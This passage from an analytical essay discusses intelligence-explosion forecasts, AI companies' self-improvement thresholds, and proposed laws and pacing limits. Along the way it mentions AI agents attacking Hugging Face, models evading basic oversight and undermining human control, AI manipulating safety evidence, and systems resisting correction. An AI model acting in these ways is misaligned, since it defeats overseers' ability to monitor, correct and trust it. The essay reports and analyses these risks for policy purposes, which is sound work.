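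Most other evidence fits more than one view. In 2025, AI models had trouble using a mouse and keyboard. Someone who expected slow progress could see a basic limit on the models' intelligence, while someone who expected fast progress could blame poor software that developers would soon improve. The automation of many tasks might mean that the rest will follow, or only that the easiest tasks came first. Toner and colleagues conclude that people may be unable to detect or rule out an explosion in advance.

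Participants also disagreed about what would happen outside the companies. A system that can do AI research might quickly learn other work, or it might need a lot of new data and slow trial and error in each field. In the second case, governments would have some time to respond after AI research was automated. The danger would then depend on how well the system's skills transferred to other fields, as well as on how fast it improved.

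### Forecasts, and the people who make them

In *Automating AI Research* (May 2026), Clark put the chance of AI research without human involvement by the end of 2028 at over 60%, meaning a system that could plausibly build its own successor. He based the forecast mainly on public tests of research skills. For example, AI systems' success at reproducing the results of published papers rose from about 21.5% in September 2024 to 95.5% in December 2025. They did less well at training small models to perform better, scoring 25% to 28%, compared with 51% for models trained by people.

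Clark did not think AI could yet invent radically new ideas, but argued that most AI research is methodical engineering and may not need them. AI agents have since solved the Navier–Stokes problem, so a lack of originality now looks like less of an obstacle.

Other recent forecasts concern different events, so they are hard to compare directly:

| Forecaster | Event | Chance | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
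| Jack Clark | AI that could build its successor without people | Over 60% | By the end of 2028 |
| Daniel Kokotajlo | An intelligence explosion producing AI better than any human expert | Over 50% | Before 2029 |
| Ege Erdil | The same | About 20% | Before 2029 |
| Paul Christiano | Superintelligence able to overthrow the government, if nothing slows development | About 33% | Within a year of November 2026 |

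Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, expected Kokotajlo and Erdil to argue but found that they agreed on a lot. Kokotajlo led the *AI 2027* scenario, which describes an intelligence explosion, and Erdil co-founded Mechanize. Both thought that even a 20% chance was high enough for society to need a serious plan. Williams (2026) points out in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* that the case for imminent superintelligence combines claims about where AI is heading with claims about how fast and how far it will go. People can agree about the direction while disagreeing about the speed and extent.

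None of the forecasts in the table is an estimate of the chance that people will lose control. Clark separately warns that small failures of alignment could build up as each model trains the next, as risk does in the repeated handovers that Engels and colleagues modelled. If an alignment method worked 99.9% of the time, it would have about a 61% chance of getting through 500 generations without a failure.

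This calculation assumes that nobody ever repairs a failure. The formula for repeated revision shows how much that matters. If people found and corrected a misaligned model half the time in each generation, K would be 0.999 and F would be 0.5, and the share of aligned models would settle at

0.5 / (1 − 0.999 + 0.5) = 99.8%

The disagreement about kind or degree is largely about whether people will still be able to correct AI systems' mistakes, and less about how often the systems will go wrong. Yudkowsky and Soares in effect predict that systems will resist every correction once they reach some level of ability, while Narayanan and Kapoor expect ordinary safeguards to let people keep correcting them.

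Many of these experts have an interest in the answer. Clark co-founded Anthropic, which benefits if investors believe that its models will soon automate research. Mechanize would have trouble justifying its business if Yudkowsky and Soares were right, and their institute's campaign depends on their argument. Narayanan and Kapoor have built a newsletter around the idea that AI is a normal technology. These interests don't make their arguments false, but they are a reason to give more weight to statements that go against the speaker's interest. For example, Christiano called for a pause shortly after joining OpenAI's board, though he was speaking as a private citizen, and Narayanan named a condition under which his framework might fail.

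People's beliefs also affect where they work. Some company researchers interviewed by Field and colleagues said that strong believers in rapid progress tend to leave universities for AI companies, which would widen the gap between the two groups even if nobody changed their mind. Safety research may lose optimists in a similar way. Garriga-Alonso quit a safety job because there seemed to be "no point" in more speculative work on alignment. If others do the same, the remaining safety researchers will be more worried on average than the original group.

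## Thresholds that companies and governments have written down

AI companies have to decide when to add new safeguards, even though experts may not agree in time on when ordinary ones stop being enough. Many companies have set this out in advance as capability thresholds. A capability threshold specifies an ability that would make a model more dangerous, a test for it, and the safeguards the company must add once a model has it. For example, the owner of the online shop might decide that an agent must have a spending limit if it can order stock by itself, and test whether it can by using a dummy supplier account.

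METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* traces the idea of these policies to a proposal METR made in 2023 and lists twelve companies that have since published one. Laws in California, New York and the European Union have built on these policies, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*.

It can be hard to tell whether a model has reached a threshold. When OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, OpenAI was treating its newest model as "High" risk for cybersecurity, the lower of its two levels. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network argued that if the attack did not count as "Critical", OpenAI needed to explain how its threshold worked. Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has already blown past its own internal red lines* (2026) also reports the view that, to reach that level, the agents might have had to exploit a more severe kind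 of flaw, such as one giving deep control of an operating system. Later, while assessing newer capabilities, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out the Critical level. A company that acts whenever it cannot rule out a level will sometimes add safeguards it didn't need, but waiting for proof could mean acting only after an attack.

### How three companies define self-improvement

The table below compares the thresholds for AI research in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, and Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), which covers Google DeepMind. The security levels come from a RAND scale, on which higher levels protect a model's weights against better-equipped thieves.

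| Threshold | What would meet it | What the company plans or recommends |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: automated research | Progress at double the earlier pace, plausibly because of AI; or models that could replace all its research scientists and engineers at up to five times the cost | Security research, monitoring of all critical AI development, alignment assessments, outside review |
| OpenAI: High | A model as useful as giving every researcher a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024 | Stronger security |
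| OpenAI: Critical | A superhuman research agent; or a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months | A halt to development until OpenAI has set suitable safeguards |
| Google: acceleration | AI use that makes AI progress substantially faster than historical rates | Security level 3, and a safety case before outside or high-risk internal use |
| Google: automation | Models that could do all the work of any Google team improving AI, at a comparable cost | Security level 4, and the same safety case |

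A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Google also sets earlier "alert thresholds", meant to warn staff that a model might reach a critical level before its next full assessment.

If AI doubled a company's pace of progress, the company would meet Anthropic's threshold and probably Google's, but it would fall far short of the fivefold pace in OpenAI's Critical definition. The consequences of meeting a threshold also differ. Google does not require its deployment safeguards for further development, whereas OpenAI applies its Critical level even to a model it never plans to release.

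These definitions all measure how far AI speeds up or takes over research. They don't cover whether a model corrects its own errors, how quickly it solves a problem, or how long people take to respond when something goes wrong. Agents translated Bun in 11 days, but that would count towards these thresholds only if similar work made the next models arrive sooner or showed that AI could replace the researchers who build them.

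Google has a separate, lower level for stealth and situational awareness, which addresses control more directly. A model reaches this level if it understands its surroundings and can evade basic oversight well enough that Google cannot rule out the model "significantly undermining human control". Anthropic also has a separate threshold for misaligned systems in high-stakes settings.

The second test for a new kind of problem uses "threshold" to mean a point at which safeguards fail, but companies use it to mean a point at which they have promised to strengthen safeguards. If a system reaches a company's threshold, that is a reason to look for failures, but it isn't evidence that people have lost control.

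### Anthropic's statements to investors

Anthropic's models do not seem close to replacing all its researchers, so attention has turned to the pace of progress. Anthropic counts the pace as doubled when one year brings as much progress as two years would have brought before. If developers normally triple both their computing power and the efficiency of their algorithms each year, the combined gain is ninefold. Doubling the pace would then mean an 81-fold gain in one year (9 × 9), rather than an 18-fold gain.

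It must also be plausible that the automation of research, rather than more staff or computing power, accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, and the trend must seem likely to lead to even greater acceleration. Anthropic can meet the threshold by either observing this pace or expecting it. Including expected progress matters because a new model's scores show faster progress only after researchers have done the work that produced it.

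Anthropic changed its account several times in about two weeks, as Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, found by comparing its filings to investors:

- **26 October:** Anthropic warns that it may not recognise a significant acceleration until after it has happened.
- **2 November:** It adds that this has already happened to it in the past, and says that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.
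- **9 November:** The system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, a document describing the model's abilities and risks, states that this model has not met the threshold, though the assessment is uncertain.
- **10 November:** Anthropic tells investors that it has met the threshold, "based on what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress.

The last two statements are compatible because one is about a single model and the other is about the direction of the company's research. But in the filing, Anthropic does not say which future models it means, how much acceleration it expects from them, or when. Anthropic had also removed forecasts for future models from METR's assessment, so outsiders can't check the basis for its decision.

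METR had already found it plausible that the models of July 2026 had crossed this threshold, although most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking they had not, as Zinner notes. On 6 November, Cotra, who had not seen the redacted evidence, concluded from METR's findings that "the 'dramatic acceleration' threshold has already been crossed".

### How the baseline decides the answer

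Much of this disagreement depends on which earlier rate of progress is used as the baseline. Suppose a company's models gained 8 points on a benchmark index in a slow year, 12 points a year in their fastest earlier period, and 18 points a year now. Progress is now 2.25 times as fast as in the slow year, 1.8 times the average of the two earlier rates, and 1.5 times the faster one. It has doubled only when compared with the slow year, so people who agree about the company's current models could still disagree about whether it meets a doubling test.

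Anthropic's rule uses the fastest extended period before AI contributed much to research as its baseline, and that period must cover at least three model generations. METR's main comparison instead uses all the progress from March 2024 to October 2025. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* points out that Anthropic improved relatively slowly for part of the time before late 2025, which could make the later speed-up look larger.

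The rule has another comparison that is harder to satisfy. Progress must also be twice as fast as Anthropic would expect it to be now without significant help from AI. If progress is v times the old pace and AI accounts for a share s of the increase, then

pace compared with no AI help = v / (1 + (1 − s)(v − 1))

With METR's estimates of 1.9 for v and 80% for s, progress is about 1.6 times what Anthropic could manage without AI. If AI's share stayed at 80%, progress would have to reach about 2.7 times the old pace for that ratio to reach two. METR would not be surprised by an overall speed-up of three times, which would be enough. But on METR's central figures the observed speed-up falls short, so Anthropic's reliance on expected progress matters. The calculation is rough because both of METR's estimates are uncertain.

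In February, Anthropic had even weaker evidence for its conclusion that the risk from automated research was very low, and relied heavily on a survey of 16 staff. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a negative one. METR agreed with the conclusion because of later evidence, but would probably have disagreed based on the original report alone.

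### What Anthropic has to do now

Meeting the threshold does not require Anthropic to stop. In its original 2023 policy, the company promised to pause development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level. It dropped that promise in February 2026. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports an executive's explanation that unilateral commitments did not make sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

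The current policy separates what Anthropic plans to do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic itself plans to keep records of all critical AI development, have AI search them for security threats and worrying behaviour by both staff and models, test its alignment methods, and publish its findings. If a risk report on a model that has crossed the threshold omits information important for judging the risk, at least one outside reviewer must see a fuller version.

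Anthropic recommends a much higher standard for the industry. Developers should make a strong argument that their models have no dangerous goals, or are otherwise unlikely to cause a catastrophe by themselves. They should also allow for the possibility that AI systems have manipulated much of the evidence, because by then AI might be doing much of the safety research. This is a more serious form of the problem with automatic monitors, because readers of a safety report would have to judge whether the systems it assesses had influenced its conclusions.

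Anthropic commits to delaying its models to meet this standard if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon match them. OpenAI's best model is roughly level with Anthropic's, so the commitment has little effect at present. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes from the company's first filing that Anthropic will slow down only if the whole industry does.

Anthropic writes in its filing that, in the meantime, the company may lose track of some processes as Claude speeds up the company's work, and that these could become "difficult for any individual or group of humans to understand and control" (quoted by Zinner). That is close to a passive loss of control. The planned records would help investigators reconstruct what happened, but people would still need time to understand them.

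OpenAI's halt at the Critical level is stricter, but it might come very late. *OpenAI’s red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* argues that a fivefold speed-up would have to last several months before it counted as Critical, which would allow about three years' worth of progress (seven months at that pace, for example, would bring 35 months' worth). The essay also criticizes OpenAI for not precisely defining a "generational" improvement, and says self-improvement was the only major risk in the GPT-5.5 system card that no outside evaluators assessed.

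It proposes a halt once METR's 50% time horizon passes two months, as judged by an independent body. The current horizon is about one working week. If it keeps doubling every 3.6 months, it would reach two months of working time around October 2027. A two-month horizon would be easier to recognise than a fivefold speed-up, but METR already has trouble timing people on long tasks and would need much longer ones to measure it.

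### Proposals to give people more time

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Dario Amodei proposes a law that would require a review period of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps build the next one. The law would also require risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators inside companies, and it would let the government block risky training. He opposes a general pause.

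The wait delays the step that matters most for recursive self-improvement, which is using a new model to build the next one. Finding a one-in-100,000 harm takes 5,000 hours of checking, which fifteen people working full time could do in 60 days and ten could do in 90. A company that started using each model immediately would have to find the harm while the model was already working on its successor.

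If every new model were much stronger than the last, the wait would allow four to six rounds a year, however quickly AI did the research. But each round could still bring a larger improvement, and a company might avoid the wait by describing a large improvement as several small ones. The wait also gives overseers more time, which helps only if they use it well and are able to judge what they find.

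On 30 November, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed limiting how far AI may exceed human ability. The Next Web reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (November 2026) that companies would agree on the limit and revise it over time. To go beyond each limit, a company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards. Altman and Brockman said they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control.

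Such limits need a common measure, and Jakub Pachocki suggested perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. If the model gives the word that actually comes next a probability p, then over N words

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × sum of ln p)

A model that gives every correct word a probability of one quarter has a perplexity of 4, as if it were choosing among four equally likely words. At a probability of one half, its perplexity is 2, so lower perplexity means better prediction. Perplexity takes little computation to measure, and it remains useful after models can answer nearly every question on an exam benchmark correctly.

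Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published Anthropic's perplexity figures on 4 December and offered to work with OpenAI on the problem. But in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, he objects that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable, is easy to game, and would push companies towards more reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning made DeepSeek's R1-Zero far better at mathematics, for example, and such training rewards correct answers rather than better prediction of ordinary text. A company could therefore stay within a perplexity limit while its models became much better at research.

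Limits on computing power have a similar weakness. Kaplan reports that Anthropic trained most of its 2026 models with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, including some that were more capable than all others. California's law on frontier AI uses 10²⁶ operations to define the models it covers, so a limit at that level can miss some of the most capable ones. A combination of measures would be harder to game than any single one, but companies would have to agree on how to weight them.

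### What governments require and propose

The European Union's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) treats loss of control as one of four risks that developers of the most capable models must assess. The others are cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The code defines loss of control as people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model, and lists self-improvement and deception among the possible causes.

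Companies that sign the code define their own measurable levels of risk, including at least one that their models have not reached, and estimate when their models will reach the next level. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, for instance, has levels for loss of control and for the other three risks. OpenAI (2026) says that it wrote this framework to show how its practices fit the code and California's law. Signing the code is voluntary, but the EU's AI Act imposes binding duties on companies whether or not they sign.

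In the United States, members of Congress had put forward three major proposals by 4 December 2026, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet*. None is law. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws. They differ in other respects:

- **The FRONTIER Act**, from Representative Lori Trahan, would set no binding federal safety standards in its revised form.
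- **The MONITOR Act**, from Senator Adam Schiff, would require government approval before a company releases an advanced model.
- **The SAFE AI Act**, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would place government evaluators inside companies and make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. The government could also require limits on how fast capabilities grow.

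Approval at release could come too late to control recursive self-improvement, because a company can use a model to build its successor long before releasing it. The SAFE AI Act comes closest to addressing the problem Amodei's waiting period is meant to solve, because evaluators inside the company could follow that work and limits on growth could slow it.

*AI leaders beg*, published by Axios in December 2026, reports that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry shapes regulation for its own benefit. The charge is partly fair, because a company that already pays for evaluators and risk reports would find new rules easier to follow than a smaller rival would. Anthropic acknowledges this and recommends sparing smaller developers unnecessary costs. But a wait before using a much stronger model would set back the leading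 companies most and give others time to catch up. The objection is a good reason to write the rules narrowly and have someone independent enforce them, but it doesn't show that the companies are wrong about the risk.

Rivals who do not join are a more serious problem. Google says its recommended security levels will work only if all the leading developers adopt them. A US law could bind American companies, which would remove Anthropic's main reason for not slowing down alone, but it would not bind developers in China. Outside agreement also matters because companies largely judge themselves. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the responsible scaling officer make the final decision on whether a risk assessment is adequate, and *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* criticises Google's policy for relying on internal judgement with little outside accountability.

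Governments may also act after the pace of AI progress has changed. Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take 18 months to start. If Anthropic keeps improving its models at about twice the old rate, they would improve in that time by as much as they used to in about three years.
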